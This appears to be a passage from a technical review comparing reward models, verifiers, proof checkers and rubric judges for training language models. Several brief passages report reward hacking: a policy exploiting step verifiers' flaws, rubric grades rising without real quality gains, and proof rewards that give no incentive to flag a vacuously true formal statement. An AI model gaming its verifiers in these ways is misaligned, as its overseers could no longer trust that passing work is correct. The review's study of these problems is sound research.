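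### Rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations for the online advantage. The simplest is that a policy learns more from its own answers than from old answers that other models wrote. They reply that the judgements on the policy's new answers still come from the old comparisons, and that with enough computation one could find the best policy for a reward model without drawing any samples. New answers are therefore unnecessary in principle, but they may still help a real training algorithm, which has limited computation.

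Another possibility is that DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference policy. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, and a fixed set of comparisons may not include answers like them. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but argue that it doesn't fully explain the gap, because adding a proper KL penalty to DPO doesn't close it and some methods without a reference policy work well. They also point out that both routes in their experiments used the same loss. This argument is weaker, because the online route applied the loss to the policy's own answers, which are the ones a penalty has to act on.

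Extra samples might also make the best policy easier to find, even if they contain no new information. Similarly, filling in more digits of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve, although the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the number of posts in the online round. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. With 600 test posts, chance can move a win rate by about 2 points, so these rises are weak evidence that the extra samples helped.

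The advantage of learning a reward first doesn't depend on reward models making better use of varied data, such as comparisons of summaries from many different models. Swamy and colleagues tested this with a narrower dataset, in which every summary came from the supervised model and GPT-4o picked the winners. An online round after offline training still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

The last explanation is that reward models work better than implicit rewards on unfamiliar answers. The experiments support this, but a difference also appeared on familiar ones. The 1.4-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.593 at predicting people's choices in held-out comparisons, where guessing would score 0.5. The implicit reward from DPO scored 0.526, and one without a reference policy scored 0.567. These scores partly depend on how confident the predictions were, and a small β makes DPO's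 predictions less confident. But the ordinary reward models were also best at picking from 25 summaries, where confidence doesn't matter. Swamy and colleagues think implicit rewards do worse because they have to learn something as complicated as a generator.

### Verifying without generating

Razin, Lin and colleagues challenge that last step in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). They compare an *explicit* reward model, which has a separate output for the score, with an *implicit* one, whose score is the log-ratio that DPO uses. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model need not learn to produce correct answers in order to recognise them, even though raising an answer's implicit reward makes that answer more probable.

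The proof constructs a policy that ranks answers perfectly but can still rarely produce a correct one. It starts with the reference policy, multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(δ/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Every correct answer then has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every wrong one, which makes the ranking perfect. But the policy's chance of producing a correct answer has grown by at most that factor. If the reference policy gets a problem right one time in a billion and the factor is 100, the new policy gets it right at most one time in ten million.

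They also tested this on Hamiltonian cycles (round trips that visit every point of a graph once). They trained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on 1,000 examples, each containing a graph of ten points, one correct route and one incorrect route. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward model picked the correct route 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. When asked to find a route, the implicit model failed on every graph, including those it had trained on. A conventional program can solve graphs this small almost instantly, but random guessing would produce a given cycle about once in 180,000 tries.

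A policy can do this by writing most of a route much as it did before training, then giving the final tokens a low probability if the route doesn't work. This reduces the bad route's implicit reward, but it doesn't help the policy choose a good first step. Razin and colleagues don't report whether their model worked this way.

### Learning the wording instead of the meaning

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit reward models to their dependence on exact wording. Before choosing each token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers that reflects much of its meaning. An explicit reward model computes its score from the numbers for the whole answer, so two answers that mean the same thing tend to get similar scores. An implicit reward instead depends on the probability of each token in the answer. Training a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" makes "Yes" more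 probable, which can make "Sure" less probable even though it has a similar meaning.

In a simplified case where every training answer is a single token and training leaves the lists of numbers unchanged, an implicit reward model provably can't learn to rank two tokens that weren't in the training answers. It gives them equal rewards however long it trains. An explicit model can still rank them correctly if the numbers capture the relevant meaning.

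In an experiment with full sentences, the researchers trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had pushed the implicit models towards the wrong paraphrases.

With only eight sentences to learn from, models can easily fix on wording, so the tests on standard datasets are more informative. Razin and colleagues trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often they ranked a pair of answers correctly:

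| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics answers with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

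The explicit models did much better on new wording, as the theory predicts. But after training on chat, the implicit models did almost 10 points better on mathematics and code. Reliance on wording doesn't explain this result, and Razin and colleagues leave it open. They did rule out two other possible causes of the implicit models' general weakness, which remained when they removed the reference policy and when they trained explicit models on the numbers for every token instead of only the last.

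Implicit rewards also did poorly in *RMGAP* (2026), a newer test of whether reward models can follow many different preferences. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model scored 55.4 on average, while explicit reward models of similar size scored between about 62 and 70. The models had different training data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the controlled experiments.

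Developers still have a reason to use implicit rewards. *Se-DPO* (2026) points out that the log-ratio for a whole answer is a sum over its tokens, so the model can score each step of an argument even if people judged only complete answers. However, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) warns that training fits only the total for a finished answer, so the score of an unfinished one may be unreliable.

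### Where the two explanations conflict

Swamy and colleagues directly disagree with Razin and colleagues about why implicit reward models rank answers less accurately than explicit ones. Swamy's group blames the difficulty of learning a generator, while Razin's group blames reliance on particular tokens. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment supports the second explanation. Finding a cycle is much harder than checking one, so the implicit model should have done poorly if it had to learn to do both, but it did slightly better than the explicit model.

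The papers are compatible on why the two-step route produces better policies. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between checking and producing may explain it, and suggest that reliance on wording may be another cause. Their theorem shows that an implicit reward model can verify answers without being able to generate them, but not how many comparisons it needs to learn to do so. Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis is about that number. Razin and colleagues report results for 1,000 training graphs, so their experiment doesn't show which kind of model would learn faster from 50.

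The formula for the best policy also removes some of the apparent conflict. The policy that Razin and colleagues construct is optimal for a reward of δ for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Reinforcement learning with the same reward and penalty would therefore aim for the same policy, even though it almost never finds a cycle. As Swamy and colleagues argue, an implicit reward model has to learn an optimal policy. But when the reference policy almost never succeeds, the optimal policy can be a poor generator and may not be hard to learn.

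Experiments from 2026 bear on these explanations only indirectly. *Aletheia* (2026) compares online and offline ways of training models to judge computer code. The models trained online were better at picking the best of several programs, by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.7 points at 14 billion, so the online advantage also appears outside summarisation. But the online training could check each new verdict against a known answer, which gave it information that the fixed dataset didn't contain. The puzzle of Swamy and colleagues arises only when there is no such information.

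*Reasoning over mathematical objects* adds evidence that the source of the training answers matters. Judges trained on the policy's own answers improved the policy more than judges trained on other models' answers. The judges trained on other models' answers had also become more accurate on answers like those they were trained on, but this gain didn't carry over to the policy. A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, which both Swamy and Razin measure, may therefore be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy.

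A more direct test would train explicit and implicit reward models on increasingly large sets of comparisons, with each answer worded several ways, and then train policies by both routes. If the varied wording made the two kinds of reward model equally accurate but the two-step route still produced better policies, Razin and colleagues would be right about the reward models, and Swamy and colleagues could still be right about the policies.

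## Programs, proof checkers and trained verifiers as judges

A reward model learned from human comparisons copies people's errors and adds its own. Some answers don't need such a judge, because an ordinary program can check them. When no program can check an answer, developers use trained verifiers, groups of weak judges or written grading criteria, all of which are easier to fool than a program.

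### Rewards from an exact check

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program computes the reward. For mathematics, it compares the model's final answer with the known correct answer. For code, it runs *unit tests*, which give the code chosen inputs and check the outputs.

Take a problem from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues published with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). A kennel keeps 3 German Shepherds, which eat 5 kg of food a day each, and 2 bulldogs, which eat 3 kg each. How much food do the dogs need in a week? The answer is (15 + 6) × 7 = 147 kg. One round of training goes as follows:

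1. The policy writes a group of answers, say eight. Suppose two of them end in 147. Another ends in 56, because it counts only one dog of each breed, a mistake that a version of GPT-3 made on this problem.
2. The program reads the last number in each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 147 and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward. The correct answers get an *advantage* of +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25.
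4. The algorithm makes every token in the correct answers more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A limit on how far each token's probability can usefully move keeps the update small.

These steps follow the algorithm in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), and other algorithms differ in the details. Unlike the filtering in STaR, this method also learns from wrong answers, as long as the group contains at least one correct one. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. A policy that solves a problem 10% of the time gets eight wrong answers in 43% of groups, and one that solves it once in a thousand tries gets eight wrong answers in over 99%.

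The check is exact only for what it tests. As in STaR, a correct answer reached by bad reasoning still passes, and unit tests can miss a bug that appears only on inputs they don't cover. The answer key can also be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues had workers solve one another's problems, then repaired or discarded the problems with conflicting answers. In a second check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems.

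Most early work on RLVR used mathematics, code and logic puzzles, where a simple rule can check an answer against the key. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extends the method to other subjects by having a language model compare the policy's answer with a reference answer. This extension covers more questions, but the judge is again a model that can make mistakes.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

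A proof checker examines every step of an argument as well as its conclusion. Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians, is a language for writing statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to verify. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Writing formal proofs used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to Hales. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem.

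On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

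The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the raw proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, though that result itself relies on set theory. The extra checks were reasonable because Lean's own checker had earlier turned out to have a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through.

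Nobody had to understand the argument to do any of this. As Torres notes, the checks establish that the proof is correct but do not explain it.

### What the checker leaves to people

Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the claim false. Lean still accepts the claim as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

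A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If the condition said n < 0 instead of n ≥ 3, no natural number would meet it, so the statement would be vacuously true and Lean would accept a very short proof. Rewarding a model for proofs would give it no incentive to point out the mistake.

The Riemann hypothesis is the short statement that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version more than a year before the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib.

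Other statements are much harder to check. Buzzard describes the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof exists, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

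It also matters which theorem a proof is for. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many with Lean code. Buzzard writes that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily conclude that the main result had been checked.

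### Verifiers trained on answers and on steps

A program with an answer key can mark practice problems but not a new question whose answer nobody knows. Cobbe and colleagues used an answer key to train a verifier that works without one. They first trained a generator on worked solutions, then had it write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the key. The verifier, a second model, learned to predict these labels. For each new problem, it chose the solution it scored highest out of 100.

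With this method, a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems, probably because it memorised their answers instead of learning what sound reasoning looks like. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers often relied on rough cues instead of checking the argument. When the generator wrote more than 400 solutions to a problem, results got worse, as the verifier increasingly picked wrong solutions that it had rated too highly.

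These labels record only whether a whole solution is right, so researchers call training on them *outcome supervision*. In *process supervision*, someone judges every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems, which gave 800,000 labels. Their verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25, and the low estimate shows where the error probably is.

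On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, each with 100 solutions to choose from, the step verifier picked a correct one 72.9% of the time. The outcome verifier did so 63.8% of the time, and choosing the most common answer worked 61.3% of the time. The two verifiers had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small models on a shared set of solutions, using the large step verifier instead of human labellers. Process supervision again did clearly better. Outcome labels from the large verifier also worked better than labels from the answer key, because a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning still matches the key.

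Lightman and colleagues also saved labour by choosing which solutions people would label. They picked solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Using the small models, they estimated that a similar rule made each label 2.6 times as useful. This worked better than choosing comparisons by disagreement between reward models, perhaps because a solution that fails the answer key must contain at least one mistake that the verifier missed.

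Step verifiers have not become a general solution. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they usually fail on problems harder than those in the standard training sets, and that language models asked to criticise each step do better. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on step verifiers' scores can exploit the verifiers' flaws. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore replaces the trained step verifier with a program. Its policy builds solutions from operations with declared input and output types, and the program checks that each step matches those types. This can rule out steps with the wrong types, but a step with the right types can still be the wrong one to take.

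### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

The verifiers described so far read a solution and output numbers. A language model can instead write out its checking before it gives a verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a model to check a solution step by step and then answer whether it was correct. The score is the probability the model gives to "Yes", averaged over 32 separately written checks.

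In one problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with streaming, and the task is to calculate how much he saves. Netflix costs $10, and two other services cost $10 each with 20% off for buying both. The proposed solution uses a price of $8 for the pair instead of $16, so its answer is $42 when the correct saving is $34. A conventional verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the price of the pair itself, identified the mismatch and gave an average score of 0.0015.

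Using this verifier to choose among a generator's solutions raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The same kind of verifier, trained only on school maths, raised the share solved on harder competition problems from 28% to 44.6%, though its scores were less decisive there. In one example it found an algebra mistake, but its average score was still 0.44, so many of the 32 checks must have been inconclusive or wrong.

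The training examples came from a model too. Zhang and colleagues kept only the checks that reached the right verdict, but a random yes or no is right half the time, so they also showed the model a reference solution while it wrote the examples. This made real errors easier to find. They removed the reference before training the verifier.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains such a verifier by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only when its final verdict on a solution is correct. The verifier's judgements of individual steps also improve, because a check that finds the actual mistake is more likely to end in the right verdict. An answer key can therefore replace some of the step-by-step labels that Lightman and colleagues had to pay for.

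### Combining weak judges

Several unreliable verifiers may still be useful together. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a method that combines 33 open reward models and language-model judges to choose among 100 answers to a question. Weaver is meant to reduce what the paper calls the generation-verification gap, which is how often a correct answer is among the 100 but the system picks a wrong one. *Selection gap* is a clearer name, because this measure doesn't compare a model's skill at checking answers with its skill at producing them.

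In the blog post *Weaver*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report that single verifiers were right only 43% to 62% of the time on difficult science questions. When at least 20 of them agreed, they were right 91% of the time. A plain vote wastes some of this information because it counts the worst verifier as much as the best. But finding out which verifiers are best normally takes many answers that someone has already marked.

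Weaver estimates their accuracy from how often they agree with one another. Suppose half the answers are correct, and three verifiers make mistakes independently, equally often on correct and wrong answers. If their accuracies are q₁, q₂ and q₃, verifiers 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).

Each pair gives an equation like this, so there are three equations for the three unknown accuracies. They can be solved without anyone marking an answer, assuming all three accuracies are better than chance. For example, if 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 58% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 56% of the time, the accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 60%.

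Each verifier's accuracy then determines the weight of its vote. If a verifier is right 90% of the time, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and its rejection divides them by 9. The other two verifiers have factors of 4 and 1.5. If the best verifier accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the odds are 9/(4 × 1.5) = 1.5, so the answer is probably correct despite the majority vote against it.

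The calculation works only if the verifiers make mistakes independently. If verifiers 2 and 3 made some of the same mistakes and agreed 60% of the time instead of 56%, the estimates would be 81%, 89% and 63%, and Weaver would give the most weight to the wrong verifier. Saad-Falcon and colleagues find that extra verifiers add less and less, because they tend to make the same mistakes on hard questions. Weaver also needs marked answers for 1% of the data, often only five to ten questions, to estimate how many answers are correct and to set each verifier's pass mark.

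Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, wrote the answers for the main tests:

| How the system chose its answer | GPQA Diamond (science) | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| A perfect verifier | 81.0% | 91.9% |

The average slightly exceeds the 86.7% that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time, scored with single answers. The last row is harder to interpret because GPQA is multiple choice, so someone guessing blindly 100 times would almost certainly pick the right option at least once. In the blog post's figures, a much weaker model with 8 billion parameters reaches 95.2% on this measure, while the 70-billion-parameter model reaches only 82.8%. A large selection gap on such a test is therefore poor evidence that the model can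 work out the answers.

Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model of about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's scores. It kept over 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by 99.97%. They trained and tested it on different parts of the same datasets, so it may be less accurate on new subjects.

### Rubrics for tasks without a right answer

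A short story has no answer key, but a developer can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as a clear plot or believable characters, and have a language model grade each story against it. Motwani and colleagues found that training on a fixed rubric soon stopped helping. The grades kept rising, but the stories didn't get consistently better.

Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, changes two things. The judge compares stories instead of grading them, and it starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 training steps. For each prompt the policy writes eight stories, and the judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares all 28 pairs on each active criterion. A story's score on a criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. Its reward is

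R = ½ × (score on the newest criterion) + ½ × (average score on the older ones).

Suppose a story beats five of the seven others on the newest criterion, and three and six of them on two older ones. Its reward is ½ × 5/7 + ½ × 4.5/7, or about 0.68. Because each story is scored against the others, the rewards don't all drift towards the maximum as the policy improves. Adding criteria gives the policy less time to exploit any one of them. When Motwani and colleagues trained on a single criterion, overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

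Three professional annotators preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, a test in which GPT-5.2 compares stories, the trained model beat the original 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. When Claude Opus 4.5 graded stories from another test against a rubric, the average score fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0, but Claude still chose the trained model's stories more often in direct comparisons.

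The training can only work if the original model judges stories better than it writes them. Motwani and colleagues say such a gap exists if the story a model picks from N of its own is better, on average, than a single story it writes. To test this, they had models compare their own stories in pairs and pick the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories better than single ones more than half the time, even with N = 2. The advantage grew with N and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

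A judge only has to choose slightly better than random to pass this test. It is also unclear how much of the gap reflects quality. If the small model and GPT-5.2 both rate ornate prose highly, the small model will seem to choose well even if readers disagree. The annotators' preferences are better evidence that the small model's judgements were useful, though they measure the whole training method and not the gap itself.

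The method also worked on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, where it raised the score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. Here, grading each answer separately did almost as well as comparing answers, raising the score by 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to health criteria being easier to check. A judge can tell whether an answer lists a drug's side effects without seeing another answer, but "clear plot structure" is easier to judge by comparison.

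### Verifier's law

Wei turns the importance of checking into a prediction. His *verifier's law* says that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. By verifiable he means five things:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
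- The verdict closely tracks real quality.
- The check can rank solutions, so it shows which of two failures is closer to success.

His example of a task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons with side length 1. A program can check any arrangement quickly, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions, made progress on problems like this.

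The law predicts that AI will improve fastest where checks are easy and exact. The Riemann hypothesis fits this prediction well, even though the finished proof doesn't meet two of the conditions. Checking 17 million lines takes far longer than a few seconds, and Lean doesn't show whether one failed proof is closer to correct than another. But Lean can check each lemma separately, so a long proof can provide many small successes along the way.

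Wei also points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that these are easy to check. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as he says, hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks to compare them with. A fairer test would put equal effort into tasks of similar difficulty and vary only the quality of the check.

Two kinds of result would count against the law. One is a task that is easy to check but that models still can't do after years of serious training. This is hard to establish because the law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so a defender can always say that the task was impossible. The other is equally fast progress on tasks that are hard to check. The gains in story writing show that models can be trained on such tasks, but they came from a small model that started out weak, so they are weak evidence about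 speed.

"Proportional" is too strong, because the law leaves out how often the model succeeds before training. A problem that the model solves once in a billion attempts can be as easy to check as the kennel problem, but the model will almost never earn a reward for it. Wei's fifth condition helps only when the check can give credit for partial progress.

How verifiable a task is also depends on preparation. Preparing an answer key, as was done for GSM8K, is worthwhile when a policy makes many attempts at each problem, since the same key can be used to mark them all. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. Wei suggests checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player" against a list of famous players, but someone would still have to look up anyone who isn't on it.

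Unlike an answer key, a test suite can check a program that nobody has written yet, as long as someone can say what the program should do. Similarly, a formal statement of an unproved theorem lets a proof checker check any formal proof that is later proposed.

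## How well language models check compared with how well they produce

Researchers use the name "generation-verification gap" for two quantities. One is how much a model's answers improve when it or another model checks them. The other is the selection gap, the share of questions on which the model wrote a correct answer but picked a wrong one. Good judgement tends to raise the first and lower the second, but both can be large at once.

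Suppose a model answers 100 questions eight times each. It gets 20 questions right every time and 20 wrong every time. On the other 60, two of its eight answers are correct, so a single answer is right 35% of the time (20 + 60 × 2/8 = 35). The model then reads its eight answers to each question and picks one. Picking at random would get 15 of the 60 mixed questions right on average, but the model gets 35 of them right.

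| How the answer is chosen | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One answer, no checking | 35 |
| The model's own pick from eight | 55 |
| A perfect pick from eight | 80 |

Checking adds 20 points and the selection gap is 25 points, so the model will seem a good or bad judge depending on which figure a reader sees. The selection gap also depends on the number of samples. With 100 answers per question, a perfect pick would probably score higher than 80, so the gap could grow even if the model judged just as well.

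### What a model gains by filtering its own answers

Song and colleagues measure the first quantity. For a generator f and a verifier g, they define

gap(f, g) = (accuracy of f's answers after g filters them) − (accuracy of all f's answers).

In their babysitting example, filtering raised accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 points. They also use a *relative* gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In the example this is 6.7/40, or about 17%. The relative gap is a fairer measure for strong generators, because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and its remaining mistakes are probably subtle.

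They tested open models from several families, which had not yet been trained as chatbots, on school and competition mathematics. Each model wrote 128 answers to a question and judged each of them once. For the smallest models, almost no way of checking brought a gain, although these models did solve some of the problems. Larger models did gain. When they reasoned in writing before scoring an answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew with the computation used in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Within a model family, each tenfold increase in that computation added roughly the same number of points. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

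Song and colleagues also had models check one another's answers. These are the gains in percentage points on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, for four sizes of the open model Qwen-2, using the probability each verifier gave to "Correct" as the score:

| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
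| 7B | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Larger verifiers help more, and a verifier much smaller than the generator can make the results worse. The low numbers in the bottom row have two possible causes. The largest generator makes fewer mistakes, so there is less to gain, and the mistakes it does make may be harder to spot. This table doesn't show how much each contributes.

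On trivia questions, filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size, even though the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues suggest this is because checking gives a model no way to find out a fact it didn't learn in training.

The Sudoku results were more surprising because, even on small 4 × 4 grids, only the largest models gained anything from checking. Filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2's score from 9% to 26%, while the smaller versions did not improve. The procedure for checking a Sudoku grid is short, but a small model may be unable to carry it out. Song and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on many examples of people checking mathematics and few of people checking Sudoku, though they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

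### Repeated rounds

In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gains from repeated self-filtering shrank to nothing within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of different sizes. Some of the apparent progress came from learning to write answers in the format the test required rather than from better reasoning, which is why two of the models improved by more than the filter could explain after the first round.

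The training also raised the chance that at least one of a few answers was correct, but lowered the chance that at least one of many was correct. Song and colleagues think the models may fail to recognise rare correct answers, so the filter throws them out.

A shrinking selection gap is therefore not always an improvement. Suppose the model in the 100-question example learned to give its own pick every time. It would answer the same 55 questions correctly on every attempt, and both gaps would be zero. But it would no longer produce the correct answers it had overlooked on the other 25 questions.

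### Facts a model can confirm but not recall

Davidson and colleagues did find a gap on facts, since their models learned to confirm an invented cure before they could name it. This probably differs from the trivia result because the wrong answers came from different sources, and a model may reject someone else's mistake but accept its own. Song and colleagues' models checked their own answers, so every wrong one was an answer the model had already found plausible. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested answers that a user might suggest.

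The ability to confirm facts also lasted longer. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, they quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts. Their ability to confirm those facts declined more gradually and levelled off at a higher point, especially in the larger models.

The researchers then changed the facts, for example by rewriting every training sentence about a made-up disease so that it named a different cure. When asked for the cure, the models began to give the new one, but when asked whether each cure was correct, they said yes to both. No training sentence marked the old answer as wrong, and real-world updates seldom do either. A developer who used such a model to filter training data would let through outdated answers along with current ones.

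GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had a weaker version of this problem. Davidson and colleagues asked them whether a song had held a particular place in the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly US singles chart, in a particular week. The models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held that place a week earlier or later.

They also asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones. Suppose Alice and Bob give different scores for a game and Alice is right. If the two judgements are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score 0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 70% of the time and only Bob's 0.20 × 0.12 ≈ 2% of the time. It accepts both about 10% of the time and neither about 18%.

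Having the models check an answer is clearly more useful here than asking them for one, but the percentages make the difference in knowledge look larger than it is, because a coin toss would accept the correct score half the time. More reasoning didn't close the gap, as it hardly changed how often the models produced the right fact or how accurately they checked overall.

### The self-verification cliff

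Competition mathematics is a cleaner test of selection because lucky guesses are rare. In the AIME, a US school competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain gave models 86 AIME problems and drew eight answers to each. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer for 54.7% of the problems but picked a correct one for only 41.9%. Jain reports that it achieved 36% of the possible improvement from selection.

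If headroom means the distance between the accuracy of one answer and that of a perfect pick from eight, these figures also determine how often a single answer was right. Call that share s, in percent. Then

(41.9 − s) / (54.7 − s) = 0.36,

which gives s ≈ 34.7. In numbers of problems, a single answer solves about 30 of the 86, the model's own pick solves 36, and a perfect pick would solve 47.

Choosing at random among the eight answers would do no better on average than giving a single answer. The rise from about 35% to 42% therefore suggests that the model's judgement carries some information, though the gain is only about six problems. The selection gap is nearly twice the gain, at almost 13 points. For 11 problems, the model wrote a correct answer but chose a different one. Taking the most common of the eight answers didn't solve this, because the answers were too varied.

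Jain concludes that the shortfall widens as models get better at producing answers, but this rests on only two models, too few to establish a trend. The stronger generator had the larger shortfall in points, but that can happen without any decline in judgement. If two models both recover 40% of their headroom, the one with more headroom has the larger shortfall. The other model, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered 43%, so neither model came close to using all its correct answers.

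The results with outside verifiers are also suggestive at best, because the differences come from only a few of the 86 problems. A stronger model from another family raised the number solved by three (3.5 points), and a weaker one lowered it by two (2.3 points). Still, the direction matches the results for Qwen-2, where small verifiers made the largest generator's results worse.

### Hard problems and persuasive mistakes

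A much larger experiment shows why a strong generator's answers can be difficult to check. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of 15 models, ranging from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, check answers from all 15. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning before judging an answer correct or incorrect.

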